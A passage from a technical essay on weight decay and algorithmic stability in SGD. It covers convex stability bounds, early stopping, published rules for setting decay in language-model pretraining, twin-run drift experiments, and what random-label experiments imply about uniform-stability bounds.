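With a = c = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.004, compared with 0.05 from the general term. The curvature a also adds to the contraction, so the stability term becomes 2L²/((a + λ)n). The sum of these two expressions is smallest near λ = 2L²/(ac²n), or 0.00004 for n = 50,000 and L = 1. When the data give the loss this curvature, the best decay is much weaker and shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

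### From the formula to a training run

For a logistic model with inputs of length at most 1, 50,000 examples and B = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Estimate L and B. Here L = 1. In general, L depends on the most extreme example, so a single input of length 10 raises both L and λ tenfold unless one rescales it. B is harder to estimate because nobody knows a good solution before training. There may not even be a best one: if a model can separate the classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Since the bound holds for every w*, any solution that is good enough will do, for example one from a pilot run on separate data.

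2. Compute λ = 2L/(B√n), which gives 0.0089. Software that defines decay as the whole fraction removed per step needs αλ instead.

3. Check that α ≤ 2/(β + 2λ). Here the limit is about 7.5. A loss with kinks cannot pass this check, and passing it guarantees nothing for a neural network.

4. Check that training lasts several times 1/(αλ) steps. At α = 0.1 this memory is about 1,120 steps, or 2.9 epochs with batches of 128. A much shorter run is no less stable, but it may fit poorly, and its length then matters more than λ. If the step size changes, λ times the sum of all the step sizes should be at least about 3. A constant step size has a different problem, because gradient noise can hold the loss above its minimum by an amount of order αL²/2. At α = 0.1 that is 0.05, more than five times the other two terms together. Lowering the step size towards the end reduces it.

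5. Tune λ on held-out data, starting with values a factor of two or three apart. The formula uses worst-case constants, so the best measured value may be far from 0.0089. For losses between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 held-out examples has a standard error of up to 0.005, so small differences between λ values may be noise.

### Stopping early instead

Limiting the training time has much the same effect as weight decay. Hardt and colleagues combine their stability bound with a classical result by Nemirovski and Yudin. Suppose SGD without decay starts at a distance B from a minimiser of a convex training loss. After T steps of size α, the average of the weights along the run has an expected training loss within

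B²/(2αT) + αL²/2

of the minimum. If αT = 1/λ, the first term equals the fit term (λ/2)B². The stability bound without decay, 2αTL²/n, then also equals 2L²/(λn). So αT does the same job as 1/λ in both places. In the logistic example, stopping after 1,120 steps at α = 0.1 matches the two terms for λ = 0.0089, while a run with decay needs several times as long to approach its penalised minimum.

Averaging also halves the stability bound, so with the best step size for a given T, Hardt and colleagues bound the excess error by

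(LB/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

This is 1.73 LB/√n after one pass with a batch size of one and falls towards 1.41 LB/√n with more passes, compared with 2LB/√n with weight decay. The best step size shrinks as T grows. For ten passes over 50,000 examples with L = B = 1, it is about 0.0003, so αT is only about 154.

However, weight decay and early stopping do not produce the same model. Suppose the loss is quadratic, training starts at zero, and the curvature in some direction is h. In that direction, weight decay moves the weights a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to the minimum, while early stopping with small steps moves them a fraction 1 − e^(−hαT).

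| Curvature h | Decay λ | Early stopping at αT = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 9% | 10% |
| λ | 50% | 63% |
| 10λ | 91% | more than 99.9% |

Weight decay and early stopping both leave the weights near zero in flat directions, but early stopping fits the steep directions more completely. Early stopping also takes less compute to tune, because one run with saved checkpoints is enough to compare many stopping times, whereas each decay strength λ requires its own run. Weight decay has the advantage that its stability bound does not depend on stopping at the right moment.

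### How practitioners set decay for large models

Most published language-model runs use AdamW with λ = 0.1, according to Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Newer rules for choosing λ start from the time scale 1/(αλ), the memory in the convex bound. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, rewrite the AdamW step as

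w ← (1 − αλ)w + αλ · (−m/(λ√v)).

In this form, the weights are a moving average of rescaled gradient steps over roughly the last 1/(αλ) updates. Wang and Aitchison trained two image classifiers for 100 epochs on between 80,000 and 1.28 million small ImageNet images, with λ from 0.001 to 1,000. The best λ fell steeply as the dataset grew, but the best time scale, measured in epochs, changed little. They found the same pattern in a language model with 124 million weights trained for about four epochs.

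Fixing the time scale at k epochs with batch size b means setting λ = b/(αkn). The worst-case convex bound 2L²/(λn) then becomes 2αkL²/b, which does not depend on n, so more data would not improve it. The rule is closer to the 1/n scaling in the quadratic example, where most of the stability comes from the data, although neither calculation covers neural networks.

For language models trained on each token once, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measure the time scale as a fraction of the whole run, 1/(αλT). Across hundreds of models, the best fraction was about 1 at one token per parameter and fell roughly with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, this is about a fifth of the run. For N parameters, D tokens and batches of b tokens, the rule works out to

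λ ≈ b/(α√(DN)).

For a fixed model, batch and step size, λ falls as 1/√D, the same power of D as in the convex formula. The match is probably a coincidence, because the convex formula contains neither b nor α. In a 610-million-parameter model, tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning the step size at six of eight batch sizes. The differences were mostly small, and the largest was 2.891 against 2.923, at the largest batch.

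*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler rule: the fraction removed per step falls like 1/T. This agrees with Bergsma and colleagues when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. Han and colleagues' results support lowering λ as tokens per parameter increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, the lowest validation loss came at λ between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. At 140 tokens per parameter, the default of 0.1 beat both 0.3 and 1.0.

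Rules for scaling λ with model width differ. A common recipe makes AdamW's step size inversely proportional to width, so Wang and Aitchison make λ proportional to width to keep αλ fixed. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) instead scales λ with the square root of width and applies no decay to embedding and normalisation layers.

During training, Apte multiplies the decay strength λ by α_t/α_max, the current step size as a fraction of its peak, and tests this with Muon, an optimiser that gives each weight matrix's update a standard size in every direction. With this schedule, a model with 932 million parameters matched the best validation loss of the constant-decay run in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

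For SGD with scaled decay, Apte proves that the gradient of the original, unpenalised loss still gets arbitrarily close to zero. The proof requires bounded weights and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. The total decay, (λ/α_max) Σ α_t², is then also finite, so it can shrink an old difference between twin runs only by a limited factor. The average pushes 2α_tL/n still have an infinite sum. With these step sizes, decay does not worsen the fit in the long run, but it also no longer bounds the drift, which grows without limit for the linear loss −Lzw.

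### When each example appears once

In one-pass training, the loss on each batch just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, so reducing the training loss faster also reduces the expected loss on new data faster. For convex losses, the stability bound after one pass is only 2αL²/b even without decay, or 0.0016 for α = 0.1, L = 1 and batches of 128 examples, so decay can improve it very little.

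D'Angelo and colleagues found that one-pass training of language models leaves a generalisation gap close to zero, even without weight decay. Han and colleagues could still measure a gap in a language model with one billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and it shrank steadily as the decay strength λ increased. But the validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6. Beyond that point, stronger decay reduced the gap but made the model worse, so the gap is a poor guide to choosing λ in this setting.

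Validation loss can also be a poor guide to choosing λ if the model will later be fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task). At 140 tokens per parameter, λ = 0.3 gave a slightly higher pretraining loss than λ = 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609), but the model trained with λ = 0.3 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger decay makes the model's internal representations easier to adapt.

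Decay can also lower the training loss, which a penalty on the weights would not normally do. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps and got a lower final training loss with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with no decay. They attribute this to decay raising the effective step size, as it does in normalised networks. For AdamW, they measure it by the effective learning rate, α/‖w‖. Early in training, the larger steps add noise and raise the loss. Once the schedule lowers the step size, the noise fades and the faster progress shows up as a lower loss.

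To test this, they trained without decay but adjusted the step size to reproduce the effective learning rate of the runs with decay, and the loss curves matched. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeats the test on an AdamW run with λ = 0.1 and also recovers its loss curve almost exactly. These results are strong evidence that a different step-size schedule can replace decay in one-pass training. In a related check, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* compares two runs with the same αλ, one with α = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with α = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, and finds nearly overlapping loss curves.

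Controlling the size of the weights directly can work as well. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with a method that resets the weights to a fixed length after every update. When the step size falls along a cosine curve, the fixed-length run trails at first but later overtakes the run with weight decay. The paper attributes both phases to the effective learning rate.

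Weight decay can affect step sizes even after it is turned off. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained with decay only early in training. When the decay ended, the norm of the weights was 12 to 16 per cent of that in a run without decay, and at the end of training it was still 60 to 66 per cent. In smaller runs, steps also stayed larger relative to the weights until the end of training than in runs without decay.

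In low-precision training, a schedule that matches the effective learning rate does not replace weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues tried such a schedule without decay in bfloat16, the usual number format for large models, which keeps only seven binary digits for the fraction, and the runs diverged midway. In a separate test at a step size of 0.001, all runs without decay diverged, while those with decay stayed stable.

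### When the data repeat

Weight decay does reduce test error in image classifiers, which usually train for many passes over the data. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that the penalty on the weights is not the reason. They trained ResNet-18 networks that ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but different test errors. The runs that started with large step sizes had the lowest test errors.

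They argue that networks without decay can keep enlarging their weights until the training loss and the gradient noise almost vanish, whereas decay together with a large step size keeps the loss from falling that far. They conjecture that the remaining noise pushes training towards networks whose outputs respond less strongly to changes in the weights. This explanation overlaps with algorithmic stability, because such outputs also change less when the weights of the twin runs diverge. On Tiny-ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product αλ and was lowest near 0.005.

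Language models may increasingly be trained in the same situation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 per cent. They restricted training to 200 million tokens and tuned the step size, number of epochs and decay together. Too many epochs or parameters eventually raised the validation loss with the usual decay, but larger models kept improving when the decay was tuned.

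| Parameters | Epochs | Best λ | Peak step size | 1/(αλ) in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 420 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 210 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 310 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 310 |

The best λ is up to 32 times the default and varies by a factor of four across the table, while the time scale varies only by a factor of two. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that more decay was needed as repetition increased, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that large decay substantially lowers the validation loss of diffusion language models.

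Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measure both sides of the trade-off. They fit the validation loss with the usual terms for model size and amount of training, plus an overfitting penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is

P · (number of repeats) · (parameters)/(unique tokens).

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70 per cent, but it also raised the loss in single-epoch training at every compute budget. Strong decay therefore helps only when the data are repeated enough times. For 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts a crossover at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the two settings performed similarly near that budget. At about three times that budget, with the best predicted model size and number of epochs for each setting, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 20.3 with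 strong decay and 23.1 with the default.

These results are in tension with the claim in the abstract of D'Angelo and colleagues that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which their conclusion softens to "seldom". They do not refute it, because Lovelace and colleagues kept the step size fixed while raising λ, which also changed the effective learning rate. Separating the effect of shrinking the weights from that of the effective learning rate would require a run on repeated data without decay but with a matched effective learning rate. If validation loss rose in that run but not in the run with decay, the shrinking of the weights would itself be preventing overfitting.

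## Measuring the drift and judging whether a bound is informative

Twin runs measure the drift directly, whereas the bounds only give an upper limit on it. The measurement doesn't require convexity or any constants, but the two runs must be identical except for one training example, and ensuring this takes some care.

### The twin-run experiment

1. Build two neighbouring datasets. Hardt and colleagues remove a random example from the training set, keep the rest as S, and make S′ by putting the removed example in place of a random element of S. The new example has to take over the old one's position, so that both runs reach it at the same step.

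2. Fix the initial weights and every random choice, including data order, data augmentation and dropout. It is safest to compute each random number from the step and the position in the batch. Otherwise a single extra draw in one run changes all the later ones.

3. Train both runs on S first. The distance between them must be exactly zero throughout. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made this check and got identical networks. If the distance is not zero, the hardware may be computing the same operation slightly differently each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trace one such effect to cuDNN, a library of low-level neural network routines. No seed controls it, and switching it off costs about 15 per cent in speed.

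4. Train on S and S′. Log the distance for each layer, for example every 100 updates as Hardt and colleagues did, and the steps at which the differing example comes up. Record the training and test losses and save the final predictions.

5. Repeat with other replaced examples and other seeds, and report the spread as well as the mean. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2021) uses 25 repetitions.

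6. Repeat everything for several values of λ, including zero, with the same step sizes. The runs should last at least three times 1/(αλ) for the smallest non-zero λ. If the network has normalisation layers, add runs without decay but with a matched effective learning rate, because decay also enlarges the effective steps.

The measurement can be tried first on a small logistic regression. With 1,000 examples, inputs of length at most 1, α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and one example per step, the memory is 1,000 steps, or one pass. The average drift cannot exceed 0.2. Single runs can vary with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the mean of 25 runs has a standard error of about 0.03.

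### What the theory predicts

For a smooth convex loss, the bound on the average drift reaches 63 per cent of its ceiling after 1/(αλ) steps and 95 per cent after 3/(αλ). In a single run, the distance looks more like a sawtooth, because it can jump when SGD samples the differing example and then shrinks to at most 1 − αλ times its previous value at each step on a shared example.

That factor is the best thing to test because it applies to every step of every run, without averaging. In the rehearsal, a step on a shared example must never multiply the distance between the runs by more than 0.999, apart from rounding error. A larger value means that the step size is too large, the loss is not smooth and convex, or the code has a mistake. An average drift that keeps growing past 2L/(λn) would also contradict the theory. A drift far below that bound is consistent with the theory, because the loss's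 own curvature also pulls the runs together. If that curvature is much larger than λ, changing λ may barely affect the level at which the drift settles.

In a neural network, the drift can also level off because the runs are already about as far apart as two separately trained networks. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of a 14-layer residual network by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, less than a billionth, then trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with λ = 0.0005. Models that differed only in this way disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 10.7 per cent for models that differed in their initial weights, data order and all other random choices.

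Decay alone would have shrunk the initial difference more than a hundredfold over such a run, so the gradient steps must have expanded it greatly. This is direct evidence that an ordinary decay value does not make a network's updates contract. As the convex theory predicts, linear models made identical predictions after the same one-bit change, but adding just one hidden layer brought the divergence back.

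Once twin runs have used the differing example, their weights differ slightly and their data are almost the same, so the same amplification should affect them. The size of the initial difference in weights may then hardly affect the final distance. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network, perturbing the starting weights by 0.001 per cent of their initial scale led to a final distance of 39.4, and a perturbation a thousand times larger led to 40.4.

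Doubling the size of the dataset while keeping the number of steps the same can distinguish contraction from this kind of saturation. The average drift should roughly halve if the updates contract and stay about the same if the runs have saturated.

### Measuring more than raw distance

Decay shrinks the weights, and this alone can shrink the distance between them. Suppose that decay reduces the length of both weight vectors from 20 to 5 and the distance between them from 2 to 0.5. The raw drift has fallen by three quarters, although the angle between the two vectors is the same. Dividing by the size of the weights corrects for this:

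normalised distance = ‖w − w′‖ / √(‖w‖² + ‖w′‖²).

This measure is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones, and in the example it is 0.07 both before and after. It should be computed separately for each layer, since one large layer can hide changes in the others. The raw distance is still worth logging because the bounds use it. But in layers whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, the gradient bound L grows as the weights shrink, so a smaller raw distance doesn't give a smaller ε.

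Differences in predictions avoid the problem of scale. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) defines one measure of prediction stability for the examples that the two datasets share and another for all other examples. The example that was swapped in is worth measuring separately, by subtracting its loss in the run that trained on it from its loss in the run that did not. Averaged over many random swaps and seeds, this difference equals the generalisation gap, so it should agree with the test loss minus the training loss.

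Estimating ε takes many runs, because two runs can disagree on many images while the signed difference in loss averages out to almost zero. In the one-bit experiment of Summers and Dinneen, the average test loss had a standard deviation of about 0.007 between runs. If the runs in a pair vary independently, it takes about 90 pairs to measure a difference in average test loss with a standard error of 0.001. ε concerns the worst single example, and the loss on a single example varies much more than the average. Choosing that example with one set of seeds and measuring its difference in loss with another avoids mistaking noise for instability.

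### The experiments of 2016

Hardt and colleagues ran twin experiments on four standard combinations of network and data: a small convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST), a network with three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10, AlexNet for ImageNet, and a two-layer recurrent network for predicting the next word in Penn Treebank text.

Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the convex bound without decay, 2αTL²/n, which is proportional to α. But smaller steps also leave a network less well trained after the same number of epochs, which alone can reduce the gap. The CIFAR-10 runs used no decay, so they do not test whether decay eventually removes the effect of the step size, as the convex bound with decay predicts.

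The drift grew less than linearly with training time, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so the bounds were far too pessimistic for these networks. In the CIFAR-10 runs the growth slowed without any decay, so a flattening curve alone does not show that decay is working. A twin experiment therefore needs runs with λ = 0. Hardt and colleagues used regularisation in the AlexNet and recurrent networks but did not vary the amount of decay.

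The drift and the gap also tended to rise together. This is only weak evidence that the drift controls the gap, because both grow with training time and step size. On MNIST, replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error made both somewhat smaller. On ImageNet, model size affected the gap much less than step size did.

The timing of the differing example mattered most for AlexNet, where the drift was considerably larger when that example came at the start of each epoch than at the end. If every update contracted distances, the drift at the end of an epoch would be larger when the example came late, because fewer later updates would have shrunk its effect. AlexNet's updates therefore probably expanded distances, at least early in training.

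Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they perturbed the weights instead of the data. They measured the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along the straight line between two networks' weights. Changing a single weight at initialisation was enough to produce a barrier, but small perturbations made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect. A twin experiment should therefore report when the runs first use the differing example.

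### Later measurements and the role of decay

Later twin experiments have mostly varied settings other than weight decay. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* changes one example in each of eight standard classification datasets and finds that the drift grows with the step size and the momentum parameter. Nguyen and colleagues varied weight decay and found that it reduced the drift of AdamW in their small networks. Sun and colleagues compared test accuracy in their image-classification experiments but did not measure drift.

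Kwok and colleagues compared 20-layer residual networks with and without decay on CIFAR-10. The main text of their paper reports that decay reduced stability, but the appendix reports slightly more stability with decay, particularly just after initialisation. The paper doesn't give the value of λ for these runs, and the runs with decay lasted 20,000 steps while those without lasted 25,000. So this comparison doesn't show whether decay brings network runs closer together. Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distance nor the loss barrier grew exponentially during training, which agrees with the earlier twin experiments.

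### What random labels rule out

A much simpler experiment gives a lower limit on ε. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one of the ten classes and trained standard networks on the result. With unchanged settings, the networks fitted all or nearly all of the 50,000 training labels. Their error on new data is about 90 per cent, the same as for guessing, because the labels are unrelated to the images.

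If the loss on an example is 1 when the network misclassifies it and 0 otherwise, a network that fits random labels perfectly has a gap of 0.9. The gap cannot exceed ε, so ε is at least 0.9. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets, so ε depends on the training procedure and the number of examples but not on the labels. The same procedure therefore has the same ε when it trains on the true labels, and no valid uniform-stability bound for it can be below 0.9.

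Zhang and colleagues ran most of these tests without weight decay but repeated some with it. The table compares the resulting lower limit on ε with the gap on true labels, for runs with decay but without dropout or data augmentation. The limit for CIFAR-10 is based on an assumed accuracy of 10 per cent on new random labels.

| Network and data | Training accuracy on random labels | Lower limit on ε | Gap on true labels |
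|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 99.21% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 87.81% | 0.88 | 0.23 |

For the small Inception network, even the best possible uniform-stability bound is more than six times the actual gap. For the two fully connected networks, it would be less than twice the gap.

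In the ImageNet runs, the gap on true labels was 0.40 without weight decay, and decay reduced it by more than 40 per cent. The lower limit on ε fell only from 0.95 to 0.88, still far above both gaps, so uniform stability cannot explain the improvement.

Unlike the other networks, a small version of AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay, although it fitted the true labels completely. This failure gives no lower limit on the network's ε, but it doesn't show that the network is stable either, because it might have fitted the random labels with another step size or a longer run. Zhang and colleagues used the default decay coefficient for each network and did not state the values, so their results don't show how much decay would prevent a network from fitting random labels.

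The argument also works for cross-entropy. With ten equally likely random labels, no model can have an average loss below log 10, or about 2.3, on new data. If its training loss is close to zero, ε is at least about 2.3, and so is any bound that multiplies the drift by L.

The same reasoning in reverse can test any claimed bound. For the logistic loss with L = 1, λ = 0.0005 and n = 50,000, the convex theory gives ε ≤ 0.08. On random labels with two classes, the average loss on new data is at least 0.69, so if the theorem applies, the average training loss must be at least 0.61. If it is lower, the run violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

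The lower limit applies only to the procedure tested, with its particular λ and training length. Zhang and colleagues observed that networks begin to fit random labels only after several passes over the data, so training may be uniformly stable for one pass even if it is not for a hundred. The argument also requires the definition of ε to include wrongly labelled examples. Bounds based only on L and β usually include them, because they make no assumption about which labels are correct.

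### Stability on the actual data

One alternative is to replace the worst case over all datasets with the average effect of swapping one example when the data are drawn from the actual source. This average equals the expected generalization gap. For the small Inception network in the table, it is 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones, so a measure based on it can distinguish the two cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also raises the possibility that a weaker, data-dependent notion of stability could work for deep networks.

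Such a measure is useful only if something easier to compute bounds it. In its weakest form, as Zhang and colleagues note, it is equivalent to the generalization gap, so estimating it by retraining would take many runs to find a number that one test set provides directly. The on-average stability of Lei and Ying partly provides such a bound for convex losses by using the training loss during the run, which stays high for longer when the labels are random.

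Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turn the experiment into a general test. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why a network generalises on one and not the other. They survey later work, including tighter bounds such as PAC-Bayesian ones, but conclude that a full mathematical account is still missing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to theories based on simplicity. If the networks could represent only simple functions, they should have had a high training error on random labels.

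### A checklist for published bounds

1. Which λ does the bound use? The coefficient may stand for λ, for αλ or for twice the λ of another paper, and decay may enter through the gradient or act directly on the weights. After converting it, compare λ with β. A theorem that needs λ ≥ β for a non-convex loss provides no support for λ = 0.0005 if β is 1.

2. Does the theorem cover the actual training procedure? Check the optimiser, the batch size, any projection or added noise, and whether the result is for the final weights or an average. Then put the real step sizes into the theorem's conditions. Some results allow only steps so small that the weights would hardly move.

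3. What do the constants include? L may bound the gradient of the loss alone or of the loss plus the penalty, and it may hold only inside a ball. A sharpness measured at one point cannot replace β. Look for constants that grow exponentially or with the number of weights, especially if the bound appears only as an order of magnitude.

4. Which kind of stability is it? The random-label limit applies to uniform stability of the loss, but not to an average over one data source or to stability of gradients. Bounds for removing an example need doubling before a comparison with bounds for replacing one. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) distinguishes runs with the same seed from runs with independent seeds, which matters whenever a definition averages the size of the difference instead of its signed value. Papers on "training stability", such as that of Saether and colleagues, mainly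 study how a single run behaves.

5. What is the bound in numbers? Put in n, T, α, λ and every constant. Compare the result with the loss of an untrained classifier, with the same bound at λ = 0, and with the measured gap. If the value at λ = 0 is almost the same, the bound says little about decay.

6. Does the bound survive random labels? Train with the same settings on randomly labelled data. If the resulting gap is larger than a claimed uniform-stability bound, the bound does not hold for that training procedure.
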